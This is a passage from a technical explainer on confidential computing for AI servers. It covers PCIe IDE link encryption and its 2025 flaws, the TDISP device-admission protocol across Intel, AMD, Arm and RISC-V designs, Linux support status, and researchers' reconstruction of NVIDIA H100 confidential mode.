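The MAC adds 12 bytes, or nearly 5% for a packet with 256 bytes of data. To reduce this overhead, IDE lets several packets share one MAC, sent with the last one. CXL has two modes for cache and memory traffic. In containment mode, the receiver holds the data until the MAC arrives and passes the check. In skid mode, it uses the data immediately, which is faster, but altered data can take effect before the receiver detects the change. Makaram and Harriman say that choosing skid mode requires an assessment of the whole system.

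### Passing through switches

Large AI servers often put PCIe switches between processors and GPUs. IDE offers two kinds of encrypted stream, and they treat a switch differently.

A link stream covers all packets between two directly connected ports. If there is a switch on the route, it decrypts each packet and encrypts it again for the next link, so the customer has to trust it with plaintext. A selective stream runs from the root port to the device and covers packets chosen by device ID and address range. Other packets on the same link can remain unencrypted. The switch forwards a selective stream unchanged and doesn't have the key to it. *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL* (Solomon, 2023) notes that a malicious switch can therefore at best copy ciphertext.

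One advantage of link streams, Solomon points out, is that two ports configured for a direct connection will fail to establish a secure connection if someone inserts a malicious switch between them. A selective stream would still work through the extra switch, though the switch could not read its data. Goncalves reports that the standard allows up to 8 link streams and 256 selective streams. CXL's cache and memory traffic can use only link streams, so every switch that carries it belongs to the trusted computing base.

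### Three flaws that left the encryption intact

On December 9, 2025, the PCI-SIG (the industry group that maintains PCIe) and several vendors disclosed three flaws that four Intel employees had found in the IDE specification. Each flaw lets an attacker make the receiver accept a genuine packet in the wrong circumstances, without breaking AES-GCM or learning a key.

**Forbidden IDE Reordering (CVE-2025-9612).** Suppose a VM writes a new value to GPU memory and then reads the same location. An attacker on the link delays the write and lets the read go first, so the GPU returns the old value. Both packets are genuine and have the right counter values for their classes, so both MACs pass. The count of posted requests should have caught the reordering. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* attributes the flaw to a limitation in how the specification enforced ordering, which let reads bypass writes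 in certain circumstances.

**Completion Timeout Redirection (CVE-2025-9613).** Every read request has a tag, a short number unrelated to the authentication tag, and the reply repeats it so that the requester can match the two. Intel's *PCIe TLP ID Generation* describes a design with 8-bit tags, which allow only 256 values, so the hardware has to reuse them. If a reply takes too long, the requester stops waiting and releases the tag. According to Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in PCI Express (PCIe) Base Specification documentation* (2025), if a new request takes the same tag before the late reply arrives, the requester can accept the old data as the answer to the new request. The counter may not reveal this, because an attacker can hold back every reply and then release them in order, and IDE does not check how long a packet took.

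The third flaw, **Delayed Posted Redirection (CVE-2025-9614)**, can arise when a device moves from one VM to another while a write it sent for the first VM is still in transit. The sender gets no acknowledgement of a write, and Yilun notes in *vfio/pci*, a discussion among Linux kernel developers, that PCIe has no general way to detect when a particular write has finished. If the stream keeps its keys after the move, the delayed write still passes the MAC check, and the hardware may apply it to the second VM. New keys would make the old write fail the check, but the specification did not give designers enough guidance on changing keys or on clearing out old packets first.

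A valid MAC shows that a holder of the key produced the packet and that it arrived in sequence within its class, but not whether an earlier write in another class has arrived, whether the requester has stopped waiting for a response, or whether the device has a new owner. The hardware has to track those facts separately, and the specification did not fully define how.

### How serious the flaws are

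Published severity scores for the three flaws differ widely on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10 and has two versions in current use. Intel (2025) and AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* (2025) rate all three as low. MITRE's *CVE-2025-9612* (2025), the official record of the first flaw, includes a higher rating from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. *CVE-2025-9614* (2025) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists an even higher score for the third.

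| Rating from | Flaw | CVSS 3.x | CVSS 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | All three | 3.0 (low) | 1.8 (low) |
| AMD | All three | – | 1.8 (low) |
| CISA | CVE-2025-9612 | 5.1 (medium) | – |
| INCIBE | CVE-2025-9614 | 6.5 (medium) | Pending |

Intel and CISA agree that the first flaw has a low impact on both secrecy and integrity. Their scores differ because Intel assumes a difficult attack that requires high privileges on the machine, while CISA assumes an easy attack that requires none. Intel's assumption about difficulty seems more realistic, since the attacker has to control the timing of individual packets. But requiring high privileges offers little protection here, because an untrusted host already has them. The PCI-SIG also considers the flaws low in severity, but acknowledged in a statement quoted by The Hacker News that an attacker might use them to breach the isolation between TEEs.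 Two days after the disclosure, CISA had recorded no known exploitation.

Intel lists its Xeon 6 processors with P-cores and its Xeon 6700P-B and 6500P-B series as affected. AMD believes its EPYC 9005 and EPYC Embedded 9005 processors may be affected. CERT/CC's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025), a notice from the center that coordinated the disclosure, covers 25 organizations. It lists Intel and AMD as affected and four others, including NVIDIA, as not affected, but includes no explanation from NVIDIA. The status of the other 19, including Arm, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, is unknown.

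The PCI-SIG addresses reordering with an engineering change called "IDE TLP Reordering Enhancement". Intel calls the new mechanism IDE Escort. The change is due to appear in versions 6.5 and 7.1 of the PCIe specification, and makers of PCIe 5.0 hardware can use it too. For the other two flaws, Intel says the remedy is new implementation guidance for TDISP, the device-admission protocol. Intel also recommends a TDX module update, expected with version 2.1, as an extra defense against delayed writes.

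CERT/CC calls the engineering change a draft, and Intel calls it an update to the specification. Neither description shows that the PCI-SIG has adopted a final version. Even a final version would protect only machines whose makers had implemented it in hardware or firmware. CERT/CC warns that operating systems and applications may not be able to detect the flaws, so customers depend on their suppliers for the fix.

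### What an encrypted link leaves exposed

IDE protects data between two chips, and the device at the far end decrypts it. A GPU with malicious or faulty firmware can therefore leak the data or return false results even when the link is encrypted. SPDM measurements reduce this risk by showing which firmware the device reports, but firmware that matches the manufacturer's fingerprint can still contain bugs. Intel's device guide notes that when a VM accepts even one part of a shared device, it must trust the component that enforces security for the whole device.

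Encryption does not hide the number or timing of packets. Someone who counts packets while a 140 GB model loads can work out its approximate size, and the pattern of later transfers may show when requests arrive and how long the answers are. DeepSniffer relied partly on such evidence. IDE has no feature that disguises traffic volume, so software would have to add dummy transfers or send data in fixed amounts, and both use bandwidth.

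The host's own requests are a more direct danger. If the hypervisor reads a GPU's address window, its request also leaves through the root port, and the IDE hardware can encrypt it like any other packet. The GPU would then receive a valid request from an untrusted source. IDE therefore marks traffic from a trusted source with the T bit in the packet's prefix. This helps only if the processor sets the bit correctly and the device refuses any request for private data that arrives without it.

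## How does a confidential virtual machine give a device access to its private memory?

TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) determines which requests may carry the T bit, which marks trusted traffic. The host configures the device and then gives up the ability to change its settings, so the VM can inspect them in their frozen state. The device gets access to private memory only if the VM approves them. It can then read and write the VM's private pages directly, without a bounce buffer.

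The VM admits a device interface to its private memory, which can be a whole device or one part of it. Many server devices can divide themselves into virtual devices, which the host assigns to different VMs while its own driver keeps control of the physical device. Each virtual device is a separate interface with its own state, so one VM can admit its part of a network card to private memory while another VM uses its part through a bounce buffer.

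The protocol runs between the TEE security manager on the processor's side and the device security manager inside the device. The TEE security manager sends the requests, and also sets up the SPDM session and the IDE keys. The device security manager carries out the requests, tracks the state of each interface and checks for forbidden changes. The host copies each encrypted message into the device's mailbox and copies the reply back out. It can delay or drop messages, but it cannot read or forge them because the SPDM session protects them.

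### The four states

| State | What the interface does | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocked | Accepts any settings from the host, works only with shared memory and rejects trusted requests | A lock request moves it to Locked |
| Locked | Keeps its security settings fixed and performs no DMA | A start request moves it to Run, an unlock request to Unlocked, a violation to Error |
| Run | Keeps its settings fixed and exchanges data with the VM's private memory | An unlock request moves it to Unlocked, a violation to Error |
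| Error | Rejects the VM's requests and must not reveal the VM's data | An unlock request moves it to Unlocked |

The Locked state is needed because the VM's check would be worthless if the host could change the settings during it. AMD describes it as a pause in which the VM can examine the interface without interference.

### From offer to first transfer

Intel (2025) sets out the full sequence in its specification for TDX Connect, which extends TDX to devices. For a VM that wants to use a GPU, it runs as follows:

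1. The host has the security manager open the SPDM session and install the IDE keys. The security manager keeps a fingerprint of the GPU's certificates and firmware measurements.
2. The host assigns the GPU to the VM in the Unlocked state. The VM sees that the GPU supports TDISP and asks the host to convert it to private use.
3. The host finishes configuring the GPU and asks the security manager to lock it. The device security manager checks that the configuration is secure before it agrees.
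4. The host proposes two mappings. One places the GPU's registers in the VM's private address space, and the other opens the VM's private memory to the GPU. Both remain pending, so neither works yet.
5. The GPU produces an interface report, which lists its address ranges and their security attributes. The host delivers this to the VM with the certificates and measurements.
6. The VM calculates fingerprints of everything it received, and the security manager compares them with its own. A mismatch means that the host altered something on the way.
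7. The VM decides whether the GPU's identity, firmware and settings are acceptable. It can ask a remote party to judge them.
8. The VM accepts both mappings, the security manager sends the start request, and the GPU enters the Run state.

The fingerprints in step 6 show only that the report is genuine, so the VM must also compare the report with the mappings the host proposed. According to AMD, this comparison can reveal address ranges that the host mapped in the wrong order, with gaps between them, or to a different device.

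Once the GPU is running, it sets the T bit on its requests to private memory. The root port decrypts and checks each packet, then passes it to the IOMMU with the T bit intact. In Intel's design, the bit determines which page tables the IOMMU uses. Requests without the bit go through the host's tables, which cannot lead to private memory, while requests with it go through tables that only the TDX module can write. The TDX module's tables point to the same page table that the processor's cores use for the VM's private memory, so the host cannot map the same address to one page for the VM and another for the GPU.

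The bit also marks requests from the processor to the GPU. The processor sets it when the VM reads a GPU register through its private mapping, but not when the hypervisor reads the same address, so the GPU can refuse the hypervisor's request.

### A host that changes a setting after the lock

Suppose a device has several slices with contiguous address windows. Each window has size S, and the first starts at address B. The victim's VM holds the first slice, at B, and an accomplice of the host holds the second, at B + S. The victim has read the interface report and found no problems.

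The host now lowers the starting address from B to B − S. Every window moves down by one place, so address B now leads to the second slice. If nothing prevented this, the victim's next write, perhaps a customer's prompt, would go to the accomplice's slice. IDE would not detect this, because all the slices of a device share one encrypted stream and its keys.

Under TDISP, a change to these base address registers is an error. The device security manager detects the change and moves the interface to the Error state, in which the interface rejects the victim's requests. A device may instead make the registers read-only, so that the host's change has no effect.

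Changing the windows at another time does not help the host. If it changes them before the interface is locked, the change appears in the interface report. If it changes them after the report but before the start request, the interface enters the Error state and cannot start from there. The host could also try to reuse the VM's earlier approval by unlocking the interface, rearranging the windows and locking it again. Intel's module prevents this by removing the old mappings before anyone can bind the interface again, so the VM has to accept new ones.

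The host could tamper with the processor's side of the link instead of the device. Once TDX Connect is on, the host can no longer write the IOMMU and root-port registers that control this traffic.

The victim of the attack therefore loses the use of the device but not the data. The VM may not be able to determine why the device stopped because, as Intel notes, each vendor reports the Error state in its own way. To recover, the VM has the host unbind and rebind the interface, then repeats its checks.

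This protection depends on the device's firmware detecting changes to its registers. If the firmware misses a change, the processor has no independent way to detect it, so the VM must assess the firmware before accepting the device.

### Taking the device back

The host can take a device back at any time, even if the VM has crashed. According to AMD, the device must erase any private data it holds before it can return to the Unlocked state. The request that stops an interface also requires it to finish or discard its outstanding packets. The delayed-write flaw in IDE (CVE-2025-9614) arises at this point.

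Old address translations are another hazard, because the IOMMU caches recent translations and a leftover entry could let a device reach a page that no longer belongs to its VM. Intel's module therefore counts the IOMMUs that serve a VM's devices and does not release a page until each of them has cleared the relevant entries.

A VM should not rely on the host's report that a device has been detached. If the VM reused a buffer while the device was still attached, the device could read the new contents. Intel says the VM should query the TDX module for the interface's state instead.

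A connected device also limits how the host manages memory. The host can normally block a confidential VM's page briefly to move or reclaim it. A transfer that hit a blocked page would fail, so the TDX module does not let the host block any of a VM's pages while a device is bound to that VM. Before turning a private page into a shared one, the VM must explicitly release the page.

### Four processor designs

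TDISP defines the messages and the device's behavior, and each processor design adds its own security manager.

| Design | Security manager | Where it runs | What the customer trusts besides the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel TDX Connect | TDX module | In a protected mode of the main processor | Intel's processor and the module |
| AMD SEV-TIO | Secure Processor firmware | On a separate processor in the same chip | AMD's processor and the firmware |
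| Arm CCA device assignment | Realm Management Monitor | In a protected mode of the main processor | The chip and its trusted firmware |
| RISC-V CoVE-IO | TEE security manager | Beneath the hypervisor | The chip and the security manager |

Intel removes the host's control over the page tables for trusted requests, whereas AMD lets the host keep supplying page tables but checks the result. AMD's Secure Processor records which VM owns each interface in a table that the hypervisor cannot write. When a request arrives, the IOMMU looks up the owner, translates the address and checks the Reverse Map Table as if the VM itself had made the request. If the host has supplied a false translation, the IOMMU refuses the request.

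AMD also requires the VM to have its own direct connection to the IOMMU. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor passes a VM's commands to the IOMMU, so a hostile hypervisor could report that it had cleared the cache without doing so. The VM has to verify this connection much as it verifies a device, because the host could offer a fake connection.

Intel restricts devices that keep their own copies of address translations. Such a device can send already translated addresses, which leaves the IOMMU less to check. The TDX module may allow this for devices built into the processor but refuse it for external ones unless there is another access control.

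Arm added device assignment to its architecture in November 2023, according to the version history in Arm (2025). Linaro, a company that develops software for Arm chips, explains that the IOMMU first translates a device's address and the hardware then checks the resulting physical address against the table of memory owners. ACAI had to duplicate this table to give devices access.

RISC-V, an open processor architecture that any company can build on, has its own version of confidential VMs, called CoVE (Linux Plumbers Conference, *Confidential Computing MC* program, 2026). A small security manager beneath the hypervisor keeps each VM's memory separate. CoVE-IO extends CoVE to devices. *Trusted I/O* (Kardashevskiy, 2024) listed CoVE-IO with the Intel, AMD and Arm designs as an emerging standard.

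### What works in late 2026

Linux shows how far adoption has come, since both the host and the VM need new code. Its developers have divided the work into four phases, which the slides for the Linux Plumbers Conference's *Confidential Devices (TEE I/O)* list:

1. The host authenticates the device and encrypts the link.
2. The VM locks and accepts the device.
3. The host sets up private DMA and private register access.
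4. The VM checks the device's certificates and measurements.

The first phase reached Linux 6.19. Williams (2025), in *PCIe Link Encryption and Device Authentication*, submitted the common code with a driver for AMD processors only, plus a skeleton for later phases. Williams, an Intel engineer, noted that link encryption is useful by itself because it may protect against interposers that record PCIe traffic. But the security manager is given the job so that a VM can later use it to verify the device.

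Later steps have moved more slowly. Kardashevskiy (2026, *PCI/TSM*) posted AMD's code for the second phase in February. A user inside the VM locks the device, accepts it and then loads its driver. DMA to private memory should then work immediately. Xu (2026, *PCI/TSM*) posted Intel's code for link encryption in March and called its target of Linux 7.1 "quite aggressive". In June, Linux maintainers took a small piece of Intel's groundwork into a development branch (Gao, 2026, *coco/tdx-host*). K.V (2026, *coco/TSM*) posted a fourth version of Arm's code for the VM in April, still as a request for comments.

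The change history of *kernel/linux.git/drivers/pci/tsm.c, branch v7.2-rc5* (2025), the main file for this work, ends in November 2025, which suggests that the code for locking and accepting devices had not reached the main kernel by that test version of Linux 7.2. The 2026 conference program lists "TDISP Infrastructure" and "SEV-TIO support" among merged features, but this probably refers to the first phase, because the program also describes the confidential computing software as "still far from being complete". It lists trusted device access and support for Arm CCA in KVM, Linux's own hypervisor, as ongoing work. Arm's device code can't be of much use to ordinary Linux hosts until KVM supports Arm CCA.

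Hardware support is ahead of software support. AMD's EPYC 9005 and some Intel Xeon 6 processors already have IDE, according to notices about its flaws. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel is dropping SGX, which the early research designs relied on, in favor of TDX with trusted device access.

GPU support for TDISP is harder to find. The August release notes from NVIDIA (2025) list confidential modes for Hopper GPUs, the Blackwell B200 and the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell. All of these modes stage encrypted data in a bounce buffer. They keep the host out, but they do not give the GPU the direct access to the VM's private memory that TDISP would allow.

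Cloud companies can run their own software, so the state of public Linux code does not limit them. On November 18, 2026, Microsoft's *Advancing confidential computing with Intel TDX* announced what it called the industry's first demonstration of TDISP with Azure Boost, hardware that handles network and storage traffic for Microsoft's servers. The demonstration transferred data at up to 400 gigabits per second, fast enough to move a 140 GB model in about three seconds. This was a demonstration rather than a service that customers can rent, and the claim to be first suggests that the technology is still new.

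Google has a confidential version of its TPU, an AI accelerator. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* (2026) reports that the TPU 8tx uses hosts with AMD's EPYC 9005 (Turin) processors. AMD is building SEV-TIO support for that family, so TDISP would be a natural choice, but using these processors does not by itself show that Google uses TDISP.

### What engineers find difficult

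**Deciding whether to trust a device.** TDISP provides evidence about a device, but the VM must decide whether to trust it. An operating system has no built-in list of every safe firmware version for every GPU and network card, and it needs some devices early in the boot process, before it can contact anyone who has such a list. Starks (2025), in *Discussion*, listed this problem first among the "headaches" that TDISP causes. Starks, who works at Microsoft, compared solving it in Linux itself with solving it in a paravisor, a small layer of trusted software that runs inside the VM but beneath its operating system. Intel's design supports such a layer, which can accept a device on behalf of an operating system that doesn't support TDISP. The operating system then needs no changes, but the customer has to trust the paravisor, which a cloud provider may well have written.

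Cloud operators move running VMs between servers to repair or update machines. A physical device cannot move with the VM, and the one on the new server has a different identity and keys. The VM has to release the old device and check the new one, ideally without interrupting its work. This is harder with a GPU, because the old one must erase the VM's data and the new one starts empty. The VM would have to reload a language model's weights, along with any unfinished calculations that the software had saved. At the October 2026 conference, engineers at Intel and Arm were still presenting designs for live migration of confidential VMs, even without the added complications of devices.

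**Using shared memory as well.** An accepted device may still need to exchange data with something outside the trust boundary. TDISP permits this, but Williams wrote in February (2026) that the part of Linux that prepares DMA was not ready for it. K.V's Arm code does not let an accepted device use the bounce-buffer pool, which is shared memory. In *SEV-TIO implementation challenges*, Kardashevskiy (2026) listed simultaneous private and shared access among the features AMD was still working on. He also said that AMD had a workaround on Turin for clearing the IOMMU's cache and planned a proper fix in Venice, the next processor family.

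A device sends the processor an interrupt when it has finished a task or received data. The hypervisor normally routes these signals, even when DMA is encrypted. A hostile host could withhold an interrupt to stall a driver, or forge one to make the driver act on data that has not arrived. The Linux Plumbers Conference's *Confidential Computing MC* (2025) devoted a session to secure interrupt delivery.

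In a December conference talk, Williams (2025) said that the work on private memory would be only a first step for Linux, with locking devices, setting rules for releasing secrets and restoring trust after an error still to follow. Errors matter because a broken link or a device fault discards the state that the VM checked, and such faults have more time to occur during long training jobs.

Admitting a GPU enlarges the VM's trusted computing base, so a flaw in the GPU's firmware can expose private memory that the GPU could not previously reach. If the processor's design allows it, the VM can limit the damage by opening only some of its memory, but the weights and prompts must be in the part the GPU can read.

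In Intel's design, the VM receives the device's full signed record of measurements instead of a summary sent through the SPDM session. A device may contain a small, well-protected component that holds the signing key and a larger one that manages the session. The signature prevents the larger component from forging the measurements, which it could do if only the session protected them.

Measurements taken at the start of an SPDM session can also go out of date, because the device can load new firmware while the session is open. The VM can send a random number and request new measurements signed together with that number, but something has to prompt the request. If the device's signing key still works, its signatures won't reveal whether someone has physically modified the device since it left the factory.

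TDISP was designed for PCIe, but some newer accelerators also share their memory with the processor over a separate CXL channel. Agrawal (2026), in *Extending Arm CCA Device Assignment to CXL Type-2 Accelerators*, explains that Arm's existing device assignment protects only the PCIe-like part of these accelerators' traffic. Arm's new monitor specification, version 2.0, adds a type of secure stream for them, but Agrawal lists several unsolved design problems. Until engineers solve them, a VM could admit the accelerator's registers and DMA while the memory that holds the model remains unprotected.

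## How does an NVIDIA GPU protect its exchanges with the processor?

NVIDIA's GPUs can work with a confidential VM without TDISP or IDE. In confidential mode, which NVIDIA introduced with the Hopper-generation H100, the GPU blocks the host from accessing most of its memory. Software in the VM and hardware in the GPU encrypt data before it enters a bounce buffer, so ordinary PCIe packets carry only ciphertext as their contents.

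NVIDIA has published overviews of this design but no full specification. The GPU's firmware is closed source, and so is most of CUDA, the software through which programs use NVIDIA GPUs. Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, therefore reconstructed the design on an H100. They added code to NVIDIA's two open-source drivers to record the drivers' exchanges with the GPU. They also replaced OpenSSL, the open-source encryption library that CUDA calls, with a modified copy that logged each call. They compared these observations with NVIDIA's patents to infer what happens inside the GPU. Their server had AMD processors with SEV-SNP and eight H100s, one of which they assigned to a confidential VM.

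### A region of memory that the host cannot reach

The compute protected region takes up most of the GPU's memory. It holds weights, prompts and GPU programs in plaintext, protected by access controls instead of encryption. A firewall on the PCIe side blocks the host's requests to the region. Inside the GPU, a compute unit that has accessed the region can no longer access memory outside it, and any attempt causes a fault. This prevents a malicious GPU program from copying a prompt into the small unprotected part of GPU memory, where the host could read it. Only engines with encryption or decryption hardware move data into or out of the region.

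The host can change the setting that turns confidential mode on or off, but the change takes effect only when the GPU next resets. According to Gu and colleagues, the reset deletes the session keys and wipes the GPU's memory before the host can see it. A host that turned the mode off during a job should therefore find none of the job's data in the GPU's memory.

### Four engines

Gu and colleagues traced the protection to four kinds of engine on the GPU:

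| Engine | Main work in confidential mode | Cryptographic role |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | Starts the chain of verified firmware | Verifies signatures |
| GPU System Processor (GSP) | Manages the GPU and agrees on keys with the VM | Encrypts and decrypts |
| Secure Processor (SEC2) | Verifies signed commands and erases memory | Decrypts and verifies, but cannot encrypt |
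| Copy engines | Move data in and out of the protected region | Encrypt and decrypt |

The GSP communicates only with NVIDIA's kernel driver, which runs inside the VM's operating system. SEC2 and the copy engines also accept work from CUDA, which runs inside the customer's program.

It is not clear which engine turns on confidential mode and signs the GPU's attestation report. NVIDIA engineers said in a talk that the FSP does this, while the company's patents describe SEC2 doing it. Gu and colleagues suspect that the work moved from one engine to the other as the design evolved. They note that the answer does not affect security, because the customer has to trust both engines anyway. An auditor, however, would need to know which firmware to examine.

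### Secure boot

Each engine's firmware has to pass a signature check before it runs, so a host that installs altered firmware should get a GPU that refuses to start. An NVIDIA engineer gave the order on the company's developer forum: an external security chip if the board has one, then the FSP, the GSP and SEC2. Gu and colleagues filled in the steps by following the driver:

1. The external chip and permanent code inside the FSP each verify the FSP's firmware.
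2. The driver in the VM places two GSP programs, a small loader and the main resource manager, in unprotected memory. It sends the FSP the loader's address, along with its hash, public key and signature.
3. The FSP copies the loader into the GPU, verifies the signature and lets the loader run.
4. The loader reserves GPU memory, copies the resource manager into it and verifies that program too.
5. The GSP starts running the resource manager. At about this point the GSP and the driver also agree on the keys for the session.
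6. The GSP starts SEC2. This happens entirely inside the GPU, so the group could not observe it.

The firmware can be stored in unprotected memory because the files are not secret and the GPU verifies its own copy. If the host altered a file, the signature check would fail. An old version with a known flaw may still have a valid signature, so the attestation report identifies the firmware version. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that CUDA programs can run only after attestation succeeds.

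The order may differ on newer chips. NVIDIA's driver code suggests that from the Blackwell generation onward, SEC2 can start the GSP.

### One secret and 44 keys

As with IDE, the keys come from an SPDM session, but here the kernel driver inside the VM runs the session with the GSP, and no security manager outside the VM takes part. The driver and the GSP derive every key from one shared secret.

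| Engine | What the keys protect | Number of keys |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | Commands and replies | 2 |
| GSP | Memory transfers, one key per direction | 2 |
| GSP | Fault reports, one key for each of two types | 2 |
| SEC2 | Work from CUDA, the kernel software and the memory eraser, with one encryption key and one signing key each | 6 |
| Copy engines | Eight engines, two directions, and separate keys for CUDA and the kernel software | 32 |

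All of SEC2's keys protect traffic to the GPU. SEC2 cannot encrypt, so no key protects messages in the other direction, including the signals it sends when it finishes a task.

The eight copy engines in the table are logical engines, which schedule work for the hardware that moves the data. CUDA has its own keys for each engine, so a program that leaked its CUDA keys would not expose the kernel software's transfers. However, all channels (separate streams of work) on one logical engine share keys.

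### A tensor's trip to the GPU

Suppose a program in the VM is about to copy a small tensor to the GPU, a grid of 256 by 512 numbers at two bytes each, or 256 KiB. The transfer uses logical copy engine 3, and the counter for this channel's transfers to the GPU is at 7. *PipeLLM* (Tan, Tan and colleagues, 2024) describes how such a transfer works on an H100, and Gu and colleagues identified the keys.

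1. The program calls CUDA's usual copy function. CUDA detects that confidential mode is on and selects its key for transfers to the GPU on engine 3.
2. The processor reads the tensor from private memory and encrypts it with AES-GCM, using the 256-bit key and an IV based on the counter value 7. It writes the ciphertext straight to the bounce buffer, so the plaintext never enters shared memory. It also produces an authentication tag and advances its counter to 8.
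3. The copy engine fetches the ciphertext and the tag over PCIe by DMA. The host can see the transfer's size and timing.
4. The copy engine calculates the tag for itself, using its own copy of the key and its own counter, which also stands at 7. If the two tags differ, decryption fails and the GPU reports an error.
5. If the tags match, the copy engine decrypts the tensor into the compute protected region and advances its counter to 8.

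The GPU's cores can then use the tensor as they would on an ordinary GPU. Results return the same way, except that the copy engine encrypts them under a different key and counter, and the processor decrypts them.

The processor and the GPU agree on a starting counter value during setup and then count separately, so the counter never crosses the link. If the host resends old ciphertext, the copy engine checks it with a later counter value and rejects it. If the host drops a transfer, the next one fails because the sender's counter is one ahead of the receiver's. Nertney and Mandakolathur add that NVIDIA's software replaces the key automatically before the initialization vectors run out.

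The CUDA code is closed, but a system built by Tan and colleagues provides good evidence for this account of the counter. The system encrypts data before the program asks for it, so it must predict the counter value the transfer will need. If the prediction is too high, the system sends one-byte dummy transfers until the counter catches up. It worked on a real H100, which would not have been possible if the counter behaved differently.

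Gu and colleagues found that channels on the same copy engine share keys but keep separate counters. Two channels could therefore reach the same count under the same key, and AES-GCM is unsafe if an IV repeats under one key. Presumably, part of the 96-bit IV identifies the channel, which would keep the IVs distinct.

Blackwell GPUs use the same basic method. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, moved 8.25 GiB from a B200 to a confidential VM and recorded 17,505 decryption calls to OpenSSL, averaging about 517 KB each. They also found that NVIDIA's driver manages its own bounce buffers, while Linux's standard ones handled disk and network traffic but not GPU traffic. If transfers to the GPU are split into pieces of the same size, loading a 140 GB model takes about 270,000 encryptions.

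Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, turned off the processor's special instructions for AES-GCM, and combined two-way traffic fell from 40.4 to 5.5 GB per second. This confirmed that encryption on the processor is part of the transfer path. They also found signs of the same design on an H200, a later Hopper GPU, and on two Blackwell models.

### What the host can still read in the GPU's registers

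The host needs some access to the GPU to manage it, for example to check its health. In an H100's ordinary mode, the host can read and change control registers through a 16 MB address window called BAR0. Confidential mode puts a filter, the BAR0 decoupler, in front of this window. To measure the filter's effect, Gu and colleagues read the whole window four bytes at a time in both modes, which took about 4.2 million reads per mode.

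| Result of the read | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Nonzero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 reads) |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| Error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

In the scan, the number of reads that returned a value fell from about 333,000 with the mode off to 1,042 with it on, a drop of 99.7%. This comparison is more informative than the claim by Gu and colleagues in their conference slides that the filter hides 99.78% of control registers. The scan did not quite measure that, since most of the addresses returned errors even with the mode off.

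Returning zeros also hides the layout of the window, because an attacker can't distinguish a protected register from an empty address. NVIDIA doesn't document most of these registers, so outsiders can't tell what the remaining 1,042 values reveal. Gu and colleagues asked the company to explain what the registers are for and why the host needs them. The scan only read registers, so it doesn't show which ones the host can still change.

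The first version of the paper, published by Gu and colleagues in July 2025, describes testing two H100s, one in each mode, while the final version describes testing one H100 in both. Differences between two cards could explain a difference of a few registers, but hardly a drop this large.

Confidential mode also restricts other ways into the GPU. Servers have a small management computer that technicians use to monitor and repair hardware remotely. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the GPU gives this computer only basic health information and disables JTAG, a debugging connection. The GPU also turns off its performance counters, which could reveal how a program behaves, as in the DeepSniffer experiment. Developers who need the counters can choose a mode that keeps the encryption but leaves them on, which makes it unsuitable for real secrets.

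### Six paths between the VM and the GPU

The drivers and the GPU exchange commands, fault reports, completion signals and large blocks of data. Most of the mechanisms for these exchanges are older than confidential mode, and NVIDIA had to adapt each one separately. Gu and colleagues identified six paths and looked for gaps in the protection of each.

| Path | Confirmed | Possible, but not demonstrated | Proposed fix |
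|---|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | The host can read information about the command queues | The host reorders, repeats or skips commands | Encrypt the queue information too |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Transfers of 4,096 bytes take noticeably longer than small ones | The host infers a transfer's size from its timing | Make every transfer take the same time, or add random delays |
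| Fault reports | The host can read a pointer that moves with each fault | The host infers something about the program | None |
| Unified memory | SEC2's queue and completion signals are unprotected | The host redirects SEC2 to other commands | Encrypt these fields |
| Memory erasure | The host can read the commands, and the completion signals are unprotected | The host forges a completion signal | Strengthen the protection of this channel |
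| CUDA | Which keys CUDA obtains | Unknown | None, but a list of data that needs protection |

**Commands to the GSP.** The kernel driver manages the GPU by placing commands in a queue in shared memory, and the GSP puts its replies in another. The group matched the numeric codes of 1,588 command types to names in NVIDIA's development kit to make their recordings readable. They then inspected the shared memory from the hypervisor, where a real attacker would be.

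The commands were encrypted, but the information around them was not, including the current positions in each queue and the sequence number and length of each entry. The host can therefore see when the driver sends commands. Gu and colleagues write that if a command takes up more than one entry, its length can identify its type with high accuracy. This is weaker protection than NVIDIA has described, since Nertney and Mandakolathur state that any request or response entering or leaving the GPU must be encrypted.

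The host can also change the queue positions. The group argues that this could make the GSP run commands in the wrong order, repeat them or miss some, but did not report trying it. The GSP would reject a repeated or reordered command if it uses a counter as the copy engines do, but its firmware is closed, so outsiders cannot check whether it does.

The driver sometimes reads or writes small amounts of protected GPU memory through the GSP instead of a copy engine. Gu and colleagues logged all 4,394 such transfers during one VM's lifetime, 453 reads and 3,941 writes. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time because sending the command took longer than moving the data. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took clearly longer.

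A host that timed these commands could probably distinguish a large transfer from a small one. This seems a minor leak, because the transfers pass through memory that the host can read, and the host may be able to see their size by checking how much of the buffer changed. In that case, the proposed random delays would not help much.

**Fault reports.** When a GPU program uses an invalid address, the GPU records a fault. In confidential mode, the GSP encrypts the fault report and copies it to a buffer in shared memory, and a driver in the VM verifies and decrypts it. The report's contents are protected, but a pointer to the newest report is visible in the BAR0 window, so the host can count the faults by watching the pointer move.

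Gu and colleagues consider the risk low because faults are rare. That is reasonable for most programs, but faults may be less rare in programs that rely on unified memory, where a fault can simply mean that the GPU needs data still in main memory.

NVIDIA's unified memory gives the processor and the GPU a single set of addresses, and a driver moves data between the two as needed. On an ordinary GPU, the driver writes commands to a buffer, adds the buffer's address to a queue, and advances a pointer to signal that new work is ready. When the GPU finishes, it updates a value called a semaphore, which the driver checks.

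A hostile host could tamper with any of these in shared memory, so confidential mode moves most of them into the protected region. But the VM can't write to that region directly, which leaves the problem of how to set up the first queue. NVIDIA's solution has two stages:

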